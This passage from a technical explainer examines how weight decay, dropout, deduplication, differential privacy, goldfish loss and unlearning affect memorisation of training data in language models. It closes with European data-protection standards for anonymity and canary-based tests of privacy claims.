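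$$w_T = c_0\,w_0 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\,\eta_t u_t, \qquad c_t = \prod_{i=t+1}^{T}(1-\eta_i\lambda)$$

The factor *c*ₜ is the share of update *t* that is still directly present in the final weights. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, call it the cumulative weight decay. It depends only on the decay coefficient and the learning rates of the later steps, so anyone who knows these settings can calculate it without the model or its data.

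Take a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1. Each step multiplies an earlier update by 1 − 0.00003, so after *n* more steps its share is about e^(−0.00003*n*). The share falls to 1% when 0.00003*n* equals ln 100, or about 4.605, which gives *n* ≈ 153,500 steps. The coefficient matters a great deal:

| Steps after the update | Share left, decay 0.01 | Share left, decay 0.1 | Share left, decay 1 |
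|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 50,000 | 86% | 22% | Almost nothing |
| 153,500 | 63% | 1% | Almost nothing |

In practice the learning rate falls towards the end of a run, so the shrinkage slows. At a learning rate of 0.00003, an update would take about 1.5 million further steps to shrink to 1% of its original size.

The model keeps its knowledge of grammar despite this dilution because it relearns the same grammar from later text. It doesn't relearn a phone number that never recurs or a rare useful fact, so cumulative decay cannot separate the two any better than weight decay could in the least-squares model of stored facts.

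The model may also still remember an example whose direct share is small. Bordt and colleagues point out that an early update changes the path of later training, so it can influence the final weights even after its own contribution has vanished. For instance, it might make the network develop a unit that it keeps using on later text. The formula therefore needs to be tested experimentally.

Weight decay shrinks the contribution of earlier updates, which helps to explain the effect of strong decay when the data repeat. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model for 800 steps per pass, with a decay of 1.6 and a peak learning rate of 0.003. At the peak learning rate, only about 2% of an update remains in the weights after one pass, compared with 79% under a decay of 0.1. If the updates are of similar size before multiplication by the learning rate, most of the final weights come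 from roughly the last third of training. The model trains on every example about five more times during that third, so strong decay can erase the updates from the first ten passes without removing any example's influence on the final weights.

### Forgetting benchmark questions

To study forgetting, Bordt and colleagues tested whether a model that has trained on benchmark questions still has an unfair advantage on them at the end of pretraining. They took questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, inserted some into the training text between 4 and 144 times each, and kept 10,000 similar questions out. The difference in accuracy between the two sets measures the average effect of training on a question, so it is an averaged form of counterfactual memorisation.

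Most of the models Bordt and colleagues trained had between 124 million and 1.6 billion parameters. When all were trained on the same 7 billion tokens of text, including four copies of each question raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in the smallest model and 20 in the largest. Training on more text reduced the gain. In the smallest model, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 points at 40 training tokens per parameter, but made no detectable difference at 300.

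To observe forgetting directly, they trained the smallest model on 2.5 billion tokens of ordinary text, inserted the questions during the next 2.5 billion, and then continued with fresh text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the model still did better on the inserted questions. After 12.5 billion, the advantage had disappeared, even for questions that had occurred 144 times.

They then took the model that had just trained on the questions and continued training it with four different weight-decay coefficients, leaving everything else unchanged. The model forgot faster with stronger decay. Its advantage on the questions with 144 copies faded over tens of thousands of steps at the default coefficient of 0.1, but within about a hundred steps at the strongest setting. In all four runs, the advantage shrank faster than the cumulative weight decay.

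This is good evidence that weight decay causes forgetting, because nothing else differed between the runs. But the strongest setting is impractical as a remedy. Reducing an update's share to 1% in 120 steps requires shrinking every weight by nearly 4% per step, which also destroys useful knowledge that the next few batches do not renew.

When Bordt and colleagues repeated the experiment without weight decay, the model still forgot much of what it had learned about the questions, though more slowly. After the same 12.5 billion tokens of further training, it kept a small but statistically significant advantage on the questions with 144 copies. Updates from other text must therefore overwrite stored examples too. This also explains why forgetting can be faster than the cumulative decay would suggest, since the cumulative decay measures only how much the weights shrink.

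The overwriting depends on new text. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions as before but then trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Its advantage on the questions shrank, then levelled off above zero. This may be why Tirumala and colleagues, who also trained on a fixed dataset for many epochs, found that forgetting stopped before it was complete.

The spacing of the copies also mattered. When Bordt and colleagues scattered the questions at random through the whole run, the model's advantage was smallest on questions whose copies happened to fall early. It was largest on questions whose copies were spread evenly, not on those whose copies fell late. A secret in an email signature would resemble the evenly spread questions, since it might appear at intervals throughout the training data.

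### Estimates for large training runs

Bordt and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat these experiments on the largest models. Instead, they continued training OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from a checkpoint partway through its original run. Adding four copies of the questions from four benchmarks to the training data raised its accuracy on them by 17 percentage points on average. After 25,000 further steps, or 13% of the remaining run, 87% of that gain had disappeared. No significant advantage remained on two of the benchmarks, and an advantage of about 2 points remained on the other two. OLMo-7B has 5.9 times as many parameters as OLMo-1B and needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget to a similar extent.

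The researchers estimated forgetting over complete training runs from cumulative weight decay, which measures how much of a past update remains in the weights. They hypothesised that models forget examples at least as fast as this quantity falls. In OLMo-7B, updates from the first 40% of training contribute almost nothing directly to the final weights, so the model has probably forgotten the data from that period. The estimate for Llama 3 405B is the first 10%, assuming its developers used a weight decay of 0.1.

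Even if the estimates are correct, most of the training data would still be unprotected. A phone number that occurred once in the last 60% of OLMo-7B's run, or the last 90% of Llama 3 405B's, falls outside the period the calculation covers. A developer also cannot put all private text first without knowing which text is private.

*Apertus* (2025) describes a family of open language models whose pretraining data included passages from Project Gutenberg books, inserted at different points. It notes a possible primacy effect, in which the models retained passages from the first 9 trillion tokens more strongly than passages from the next 3 trillion. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models trained with a method that leaves selected tokens out of the loss to prevent memorisation, and their overall reproduction of the inserted passages was no better than the baseline. Still, if models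 simply forgot the earliest data first, the pattern would be the reverse.

Bordt and colleagues warn against applying their results to privacy, because random strings and other unique information may behave differently from benchmark questions. A plausible reason is that a question about how to close a cabinet shares words and ideas with much other text, so later updates keep changing the weights used to answer it. A random number shares much less with other text, so fewer updates may disturb the model's memory of it.

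Their measure could also miss a few questions that the model still remembers. Suppose a model has forgotten 1,980 of 2,000 questions but remembers the other 20 perfectly. If it normally gets 42% right, those 20 raise its accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points. The margin of error was about one point even with 10,000 questions, so the model would appear to have forgotten everything.

### A smaller gap under stronger decay

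Han and colleagues looked for an effect of weight decay across the whole training set. They trained one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models on 20 tokens per parameter, using a range of decay coefficients. Each increase in weight decay narrowed the gap between training and validation loss.

This gap is almost exactly counterfactual memorisation averaged over the training data, so stronger decay must have reduced memorisation on average. The result does not show which examples the models memorised less. A run of this kind covers about 20 billion tokens, so a thousand completely memorised nine-digit numbers would add only 0.0000015 bits per token to the gap. Decay could therefore halve the gap even if the model still memorised all of these numbers completely.

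A smaller gap between training and validation loss does not always mean a better model, since a network that had learned nothing would have no gap. In these runs, validation loss was lowest at a weight decay of 0.6, but the gap continued to shrink at higher values.

### Rare and repeated passages in Pythia

Results for individual passages are less reassuring than the averages. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They counted a passage as memorised if the finished model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They called memorised passages "recited" if they had more than five copies in the training data and "recollected" if they had five or fewer. Two control groups contained passages that had similar numbers of copies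 but that the model could not reproduce. Each of the four groups contained 32 passages, so the results for each model are based on 128 passages.

The model's loss on the recited passages diverged from its loss on the controls by step 256, and its loss on the recollected passages did so by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the one-billion-parameter model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages, nearly twice the share for the controls.

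Eichin and colleagues conclude that much of the memorisation happens very early, but this is doubtful for the recollected passages. If five copies of a passage are placed randomly in the training data, the chance that any appears by step 1,000 is about one in twenty. Memorisation therefore cannot explain why most of these passages had separated from the controls by then. They were probably easier to predict from the start, or resembled other passages that the model had already trained on. The controls had similar numbers of copies but were not necessarily as predictable.

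The more informative part of the study asks which parts of each training step help or harm a memorised passage. A small change in the weights alters the loss on a passage according to the passage's gradient. For the change due to weight decay, which subtracts ηλ*w*, the effect is approximately

$$\Delta \ell(x) \approx -\eta\lambda\; w \cdot \nabla \ell(x)$$

Weight decay works against passage *x* if shrinking the weights raises the loss on it. Eichin and colleagues also computed how the passage's own gradient and the rest of the training batch affect that loss. For each, they calculated an alignment, which is 1 if the update moves the weights in the best direction for the passage, 0 if it moves them at right angles to that direction, and −1 if it moves them the opposite way.

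In the one-billion-parameter model, both weight decay and updates from other text worked against memorisation of the recited passages for most of training, mainly in the lower layers. Such passages seem to need many copies because the model repeatedly forgets and relearns them. For the recollected passages, both effects were much weaker. Updates from other text were close to neutral on average, and the effect of weight decay approached zero in the second half of training. In larger models, the forgetting effects were weaker still. In the largest, weight decay on average slightly lowered the loss on memorised passages.

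Recollected passages matter more for privacy, because a secret usually has few copies and developers can remove many repeated passages before training. The questions in Bordt and colleagues' experiment had up to 144 copies each, which makes them more like recited passages. The experiment may therefore have measured forgetting on the kind of material that weight decay affects most.

The comparison shows only that little was eroding the rare passages that survived, not that weight decay spares rare passages in general. Eichin and colleagues chose the recollected passages because the finished model could still reproduce them. If decay had erased other rare passages, these would have failed the extraction test and been eligible for the control group.

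The calculations also involve several approximations. The Pythia developers did not release the optimiser's state, so Eichin and colleagues simulated one training step at each saved checkpoint. They left out AdamW's running average of past gradients and estimated its running average of squared gradients from 256 other sequences. They also inserted each passage into the simulated batch instead of finding the step at which the model had trained on it. When Eichin and colleagues repeated the extraction test, about 10% to 20% of the passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorised failed it, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

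Pythia used a weight decay of only 0.01, a tenth of the usual value. At a constant learning rate of 0.0003, about two thirds of an update's direct contribution to the weights would remain after 130,000 steps. Decay that weak could not have erased much, whatever its direction. Eichin and colleagues did not train models with other decay values, so the rare passages might not have survived a decay of 0.1 or 1.

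## What lowers memorisation, and how far regularisers can be relied on

Dropout and weight decay act in the same way on everything a network learns. Other methods act on individual examples or tokens, and some of them lower memorisation far more. In the canary experiments of Carlini and colleagues, differentially private training cut exposure from 31 bits to less than 4, which neither regulariser achieved, but it made the model less accurate and training much slower. Methods with smaller drawbacks mostly stop models from reproducing long or repeated passages, and they can miss a short secret that occurs once. Regularisers are still useful alongside these methods, but developers have to test a model before claiming that it has not memorised secrets.

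### Removing duplicates

*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) found that language models very rarely generate passages that occur only once in the training data, and that reproduction rises faster than the number of copies. A passage with ten copies therefore turns up in a model's output more than ten times as often as a passage with one, so removing nine of the ten copies should cut reproduction by more than nine tenths.

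*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) generated 100,000 unprompted samples from each of several models. The model trained on the original data copied more than 1% of its tokens from the training set in exact stretches of 50 tokens, about ten times the share for models trained on deduplicated data. Carlini, Lee and colleagues then prompted these models with training text. Removing exact duplicates lowered the share of passages that the model reproduced from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, but made no difference for those with more than about 100. They suspect that versions of a much-copied text differ slightly, so that no practical definition of a duplicate catches them all.

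Deduplication reduced memorisation only slightly in the Pythia models. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) suggests this may be because the models went through the deduplicated data about one and a half times. Repeated passes restore some of the repetition that deduplication removes, and a developer who makes eight passes over a small dataset shows the model every passage eight times.

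Deduplication does not reduce memorisation of a phone number that occurs in only one email. It may also miss a number in an email signature, because the messages that share the signature otherwise have little text in common.

A developer can instead search for secrets and delete them before training. Carlini and colleagues recommend this but warn that lists of forbidden patterns miss secrets with unfamiliar formats or typing errors. They tried to automate the search by training two models on separate parts of the data and deleting the sentences on which the models' probabilities disagreed. The method missed some secrets, and it can't detect one that appears in both parts, because both models will have trained on it.

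### Differentially private training

Differentially private training limits the influence of every example, so nobody has to identify the secrets first. It replaces the ordinary gradient step with four operations:

1. Compute a separate gradient *g*ᵢ for each of the *B* examples in the batch.
2. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it to a maximum length *L* if it is longer.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise drawn from a normal distribution.
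4. Divide by *B* and use the result to update the weights.

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left\{1, \frac{L}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right\} + \text{noise}\right)$$

A canary tends to have a large gradient, because the model predicts it badly at first. Clipping prevents it from moving the weights much further than an ordinary sentence does, and noise on the scale of *L* hides whether it was in the batch. Weight decay shrinks the weights after the program has combined the gradients of all the examples, so it can't single out an example with an unusually large gradient.

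The formal guarantee compares training on a dataset *D* with training on a dataset *D*′ that differs from it in one example. For any set *S* of possible resulting models,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. Suppose *S* is the set of models that rank a particular nine-digit canary first among all billion candidates. A model that wasn't trained on the canary has a one-in-a-billion chance of being in *S*. If δ is also one in a billion, training on the canary can raise that chance to at most about 4 in a billion when ε is 1.21, and to about one in 5 million when ε is 5.26. When ε is 89, the formula gives a limit far above 1, so it doesn't restrict the chance at all.

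Carlini and colleagues trained seven private versions of their small character model for 100 epochs on the financial news with one canary added. Most used RMSProp, a forerunner of the Adam optimiser.

| Training | ε | Test loss | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSProp, not private | None | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| RMSProp, private | 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| RMSProp, private | 200,000,000 | 1.32 | 3.2 |
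| RMSProp, private | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| RMSProp, private | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| RMSProp, private | 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| RMSProp, private | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| Plain gradient descent, not private | None | 1.86 | 9.5 |
| Plain gradient descent, private | Infinite | 2.11 | 3.6 |

Carlini and colleagues could extract the canary only from the non-private RMSProp model. Canaries that a model hasn't memorised often score as high by chance as those in the seven private models, so each private result is compatible with no memorisation. But all seven scores are above the chance median of 1 bit, which would happen by chance about once in 128 times if the results were independent. They conclude that private training "fully eliminates" memorisation, but one canary per model is too few to rule out a slight effect.

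The private models did not avoid memorisation simply by learning less. A non-private model trained with plain gradient descent had a higher test loss than any of the private RMSProp models, yet its exposure was 9.5.

Exposure also stayed low when ε was a billion, where the formal guarantee is meaningless. That run added very little noise, so clipping probably caused most of the reduction in exposure, although the experiment did not test clipping alone. A developer could therefore get much of the practical benefit with a modest loss of accuracy, but would have only the canary test, not a formal guarantee, to support a claim of privacy.

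The best private model had a test loss about 8% higher than the ordinary one, and at ε = 1.21 the increase was 36%. Private training also took 10 to 100 times as long. By Feldman's argument, limiting every example's influence also removes rare facts that would have helped with new data. The privacy guarantee weakens quickly if a secret occurs in several examples. With ten copies, the chance of ranking the canary first at ε = 1.21 could be as high as about one in 4,000, so private training works best after deduplication.

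### Goldfish loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed leaving some tokens out of the loss. The model still reads these tokens as context for later ones, but it never trains to predict them:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\sum_i G_i}\sum_i G_i \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_{<i}), \qquad G_i = 0 \text{ or } 1$$

Suppose one token in ten has *G*ᵢ = 0. A 50-token stretch then contains about five such tokens. If the model can guess each one from the context 40% of the time, it reproduces the whole stretch only about 1% of the time. Hans and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 models with billions of parameters in this way and found much less extractable text, with little or no drop in benchmark scores.

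The gaps have to stay in the same places when a passage recurs. If the program chose new ones on every pass, the model would eventually train on every token, much as ordinary dropout lets a wrong label influence every unit over many epochs. The program therefore uses a hash of the preceding tokens to determine whether the model trains on the next one. A hash turns a piece of text into a random-looking number that is always the same for the same text.

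The largest test is on the Apertus models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) inserted passages from Project Gutenberg books into the training data between 1 and 128 times. They then prompted the finished models with up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 with the original, using ROUGE-L. This score measures the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, not necessarily side by side, as a share of the original's length. It therefore detects many near copies as well as exact ones.

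| Times inserted | ROUGE-L, most probable token each time | ROUGE-L, random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 0.175 |
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.178 |
| 16 | 0.184 | 0.177 |
| 128 | 0.188 | 0.180 |

The table shows the 70-billion-parameter model with 500-token prompts. Even after 128 exposures, its output was barely closer to the original than for books it had not trained on. Hernández-Cano and colleagues added random sampling because always choosing the most probable token tended to produce repetitive loops, which could have hidden memorised text. The evaluation did not include an equally large model trained with the ordinary loss, so it is uncertain how much of the result is due to goldfish loss and how much to forgetting over 15 trillion tokens.

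The one clear failure was on canonical works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the Bible, which were the source of all 22 test passages, out of 10,672, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.7 or more. The web contains many slightly different versions of these texts. Apertus chose the gaps by hashing the preceding 50 tokens, so a single different token changes the gaps for the next 50. The inserted passages had a line break about every 21.5 tokens, so a web version with different line breaks would have different gaps almost throughout. If one token in ten is missing from each version and the gaps are independent, only one in a hundred is missing from both, and a 50-token stretch has a 60% chance of containing no shared gap.

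Leaving out tokens protects short secrets poorly, which tests on book passages can't detect. If a nine-digit number takes up nine tokens and one in ten is left out, the chance that the model trains on every digit is 39%. If it misses one digit, an attacker has ten possibilities to try, and the number's exposure falls by at most 3.3 of its 29.9 bits.

### Predicting what a model will memorise

Fine-tuning datasets are often small enough for a developer to inspect. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) tried to identify in advance which sequences a model was likely to memorise. They fine-tuned a model once on a million sequences, recorded which ones it could reproduce that the original model could not, and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier's inputs include how well a sequence compresses, how low a probability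 the original model assigns it, and how much a single gradient step on the sequence lowers its loss. Applying the classifier to new data requires no further fine-tuning.

They then removed the 10% of sequences with the highest predicted risk and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 1.5B on the rest. As a control, they also removed a random 10%. The figures are the share of sequences for which the model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly:

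| Dataset | All data | Random 10% removed | Riskiest 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 4.87% | 4.54% | 2.90% |
| The Stack (computer code) | 3.72% | 3.65% | 1.87% |
| OpenWebMath (mathematics) | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.01% |
| PG-19 (books) | 0.072% | 0.067% | 0 |
| FineWeb (web text) | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0 |

Performance suffered little. Perplexity on new text from the same source rose by at most 1.6%, and accuracy on each of five benchmarks changed by at most 1.7 points. All these runs used weight decay of 0.01, but it could not have had much effect in a single pass over the data.

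The sequences that the models memorised tended to be predictable, compressible and quick to learn, and they usually shared more text with the rest of the fine-tuning data than similar sequences that were not memorised. Templates and boilerplate fit this description, which may explain why removing the memorised sequences did so little harm. A random number in a single email is the opposite in most of these respects. The classifier's training labels also count only exact reproduction of 50 tokens as memorisation, so it classifies a partly stored secret as harmless. It is good at finding what an extraction test would find, but is probably poor at finding passwords.

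Slack and Al Moubayed's stopping rule watches for memorisation during the run instead, by tracking how many short runs of tokens, or n-grams, the model copies. They also built the same signal into the loss, as a penalty on short runs of tokens to which the model gives much more confidence than the original model did. This requires running the original model alongside the one in training. Slack and Al Moubayed compared both methods with goldfish loss on six models of 2.8 to 70 billion parameters:

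| Method | Examples reproduced exactly | Loss of task performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | – |
| Stopping on the n-gram signal | 8.3% | 7.8 points |
| Goldfish loss | 6.1% | 5.2 points |
| Penalty on copied n-grams | 5.5% | 5.0 points |

Goldfish loss reduced memorisation less here than in Apertus, and it had greater drawbacks. The continuations were only 20 tokens long, so fewer tokens were left out of the loss, and training repeated a few thousand examples up to eight times.

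The stopping rule also depends on an average over 5,000 examples, so a model can fully memorise a few secrets while the average is still below the threshold. Validation loss is a poor guide to memorisation for the same reason.

### Removing memorised text afterwards

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, compared 17 methods, most of which they applied after training. They trained small GPT-2-style models on number sequences or Wikipedia text, in which they had corrupted a few sequences. A model had memorised a corrupted sequence if it reproduced the corruption exactly. Every model trained with an L2 penalty, and some had another regulariser as well:

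| Method, in addition to the L2 penalty | Number sequences: memorised | Accuracy | Wikipedia: memorised | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 97.0% | 13.1% | 56.9 |
| Spectral norm penalty | 0.05% | 96.8% | 16.5% | 57.6 |
| Loss truncation | 12.0% | 95.3% | 12.9% | 57.3 |
| Example-tied dropout | 0% | 41.6% | 0% | Infinite |
| Further training on clean and extra data | 0% | 97.0% | 0% | 51.8 |
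| BalancedSubnet | 0.06% | 96.1% | 0% | 57.2 |

The spectral norm penalty discourages weights that amplify small changes in the input. Loss truncation skips the examples with the highest loss. Example-tied dropout, which had removed memorised wrong labels from image classifiers, prevented these models from learning the task. BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method, tries to remove particular training data from a trained model. It searches for weights that are needed for the memorised sequences but not for other text, and sets them to zero.

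Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that regularisers are slow and ineffective. This conclusion is too broad, because they did not test ordinary dropout or vary the L2 penalty. Their results do show that a model trained with an L2 penalty can still memorise a third of the corrupted sequences. They also leave an exception out of their summary. In a second Wikipedia experiment, where a trigger phrase preceded a fixed wrong continuation, the spectral norm penalty and loss truncation lowered memorisation from 100% to 17% and 14%, respectively.

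Unlearning also worked on larger models. With BalancedSubnet, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model exactly reproduced 7% of a set of known memorised passages, down from 89%, while its perplexity rose from 19.5 to 22.7. But the method needs a list of the passages to remove, so a developer can't use it to remove a phone number they don't know the model has stored.

Removing part of the network can suppress copying without such a list, but it may leave traces of memorisation in the model. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads, which relate each token to earlier ones. They chose heads that the model did not need for predicting Wikipedia text. With 32-token prompts, the model then reproduced 91.5% fewer passages exactly. However, the gap between the scores of its two most probable tokens was still about twice as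 large on memorised text as on other text. This may be because memorised text is easier to predict, or because traces of memorisation remain. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that reproducing fewer passages does not guarantee privacy.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it acts on | Effect on the generalisation gap | Effect on single stored examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Random units at each step | Often narrows it when data repeat | No clear effect on a canary; makes training images harder to detect |
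| Weight decay | Every weight at each step | Narrows it in pretraining | No effect on a canary at the strength tested; speeds up forgetting of repeated questions |
| Removing duplicates | Extra copies of a passage | Uncertain | None if the example occurs once |
| Differentially private training | Each example's gradient | Limits it when ε is small | Brings a canary close to chance |
| Goldfish loss | Selected tokens | Probably narrows it slightly | Breaks up long passages; can miss short secrets |
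| Removing predicted sequences | Sequences that are easy to learn | Probably small | Removes many reproducible passages; likely to miss random secrets |
| Stopping on the n-gram signal | The length of the run | Probably narrows it | Halves exact copying on average; protects no particular example |
| Unlearning | Weights tied to listed passages | Unknown | Removes most exact copying of those passages |

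Several entries for the gap are inferences, because the experiments measured memorisation but didn't report the gap. Private training limits the gap because it limits every counterfactual score in the average. With goldfish loss, the omitted tokens are almost like new data, so they should add little to the gap. Removing duplicates could narrow or widen the gap. It takes out text with a very low training loss, which narrows the gap, but it may also remove training passages that have near copies in the validation set, which widens the gap by making the validation text harder to predict.

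### What data-protection authorities accept as evidence

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB counts regularisation against overfitting as one of the factors, listed earlier, that support a model's anonymity, but it sets a standard that regularisation can't meet alone. It says that information about people may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A national authority should accept a claim of anonymity only if it has sufficient evidence, taking into account the means that someone could reasonably use, that "personal data, related to the training data, cannot be extracted" from the model and that any output "does not relate to the data subjects whose personal data was used" in training. The EDPB also names membership inference as a realistic way of getting information out of a model.

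Both conditions concern what someone can extract from the finished model, whereas a dropout rate describes how the developer trained it. Checklists can obscure this difference. JD Supra's *How Anonymous Is Your AI Model?*, a summary of the opinion for companies, lists reducing overfitting alongside differential privacy under training choices, although the two had very different effects on a canary.

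French guidance takes the same approach. In July 2025, CNIL published recommendations on how to analyse and document whether a model falls under the GDPR (CNIL, 2025). Under its January 2026 guidance, the answer depends on whether someone could extract personal data by "means that are reasonably likely to be used". A low generalisation gap might support such an analysis, but CNIL warns that it isn't conclusive.

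### What a gap or a setting entitles a developer to claim

A small gap can put an upper limit on how many examples a model has strongly memorised. If no example has a negative counterfactual score and the average score is *g* bits, the share of examples scoring *s* bits or more can't exceed *g*/*s*, since a larger share would push the average above *g*. For a million emails and a gap of 0.1 bits per email, at most about 3,300 can contain a fully memorised nine-digit number, which takes 29.9 bits. Exposing 3,300 people would still be a serious privacy failure. If some scores are negative, the limit is unreliable, because they can offset positive ones in the average.

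Dropout made training images much harder to detect in Jebreel and colleagues' network but had no significant effect on the canary, so a dropout rate is weak evidence of how much a model has memorised unless it is backed by a test on similar data.

The effect of a weight-decay coefficient depends on the learning rate and the length of the run. A developer can calculate the cumulative weight decay, but that figure doesn't show whether the model remembers a particular example, and it can't rule out memorisation of secrets that appear near the end of training.

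A developer can claim that a regulariser reduced memorisation only after comparing models trained with and without it. Even if the comparison shows a reduction, the model could still have memorised enough for someone to extract training data.

### Regularisers as one layer

Dropout and weight decay are still worth using. They add almost no computation, and developers often use weight decay anyway. Both made image classifiers' training data harder to detect, though they moderately reduced accuracy. Weight decay also speeds up forgetting during pretraining.

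Regularisers may work better when combined with other methods. In the least-squares model of stored facts, weight decay weakens a fact with one copy much more than a fact with ten, so removing nine of the ten copies makes the same weight decay far more effective. Dropout weakens both facts equally, so deduplication does not make it more effective in this model.

Combining methods helps less when they fail on the same material. Deduplication and goldfish loss are both less effective on slightly different versions of a text. The stopping rule, Borkar and colleagues' classifier and goldfish loss all target the copying of passages, so all three could miss the same nine-digit number. Private training covers that case, as does deleting the number before training, if someone finds it. Searching the data for known kinds of secret is most useful to developers who can't use private training, because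 the other methods are weakest against such secrets.

### A test that would support a stronger claim

The most direct evidence comes from canaries, which are random secrets that the developer adds to the training data in different numbers of copies. The developer then trains the model as planned and measures what it has memorised.

The number of copies matters because memorisation can set in abruptly. Carlini and colleagues trained two versions of a word-level language model with different settings to nearly the same accuracy. A canary that occurred nine times became extractable from one model, while the other memorised it much less. Neither a test with one copy nor a comparison of accuracy would have revealed this difference. A sensible range is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the largest number of copies that a real secret is likely to have after deduplication. The copies should be spread over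 the whole run, with some canaries appearing only near the end, when the least training remains to erase them.

The test needs the real training recipe, including the model size, number of passes, batch size and regularisers. A smaller pilot can be misleading. Borkar and colleagues found that making a model ten times larger multiplied the share of memorised sequences by between 2.5 and 6.8, depending on the dataset. Their 14-billion-parameter model memorised nearly everything that a 0.5-billion-parameter model did, and much more. To isolate the effect of a regulariser, the developer also needs a second model trained without it.

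Each canary should have its own opening words, because a model that has memorised hundreds of numbers that follow the same phrase has to divide its probability among them. Some should resemble the secrets in the data, and others should be as unusual as possible. The developer should also leave a set of similar canaries out of the training data, because their scores show how often high exposure arises by chance.

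The developer should measure both exposure and extraction, since no single score is enough. In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, extraction never succeeded when estimated exposure was below 31 bits and always succeeded above 33. For longer text, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes two refinements of extraction. One generates many random continuations and calculates the probability that at least one contains the secret. The other also counts near matches, judged by the number of edits separating the output from the original.

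Near matches matter because a method can suppress exact copies without suppressing the content. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) tested a technique that adjusts a language model's internal activity while it generates text. At a weak setting, exact copying fell, but the share of outputs that were close to the original in meaning without copying it rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Some of that resemblance may not come from memorisation, since two continuations of the same prompt often have similar meanings.

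The results should include the worst cases as well as the average, as these invented figures for 300 canaries at each number of copies illustrate:

| Copies of each canary | Average exposure | Canaries ranked first | Highest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 6 | 29.9 |
| 16 | 10.0 | 90 | 29.9 |

With four copies of each canary, the average exposure is only slightly above the 1.44 bits expected by chance, but the model has fully memorised six of the 300 canaries. Reporting only the average would make this model look safe.

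The number of canaries determines how strong a claim the test can support. If none of *m* independent canaries reaches the threshold, the true rate is below about 3/*m*, with 95% confidence. This upper limit is 26% for ten canaries and 1% for 300. The developer in this example could therefore claim that fewer than 1% of secrets that occur once and resemble the canaries would rank first after training with this recipe.

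Such a claim is about artificial secrets, but the EDPB's conditions concern real people. A developer who has the training data can also try to extract its real phone and account numbers from the model, as Carlini and colleagues did with the Enron emails. If this succeeds, the model is not anonymous, even if its generalisation gap is small.
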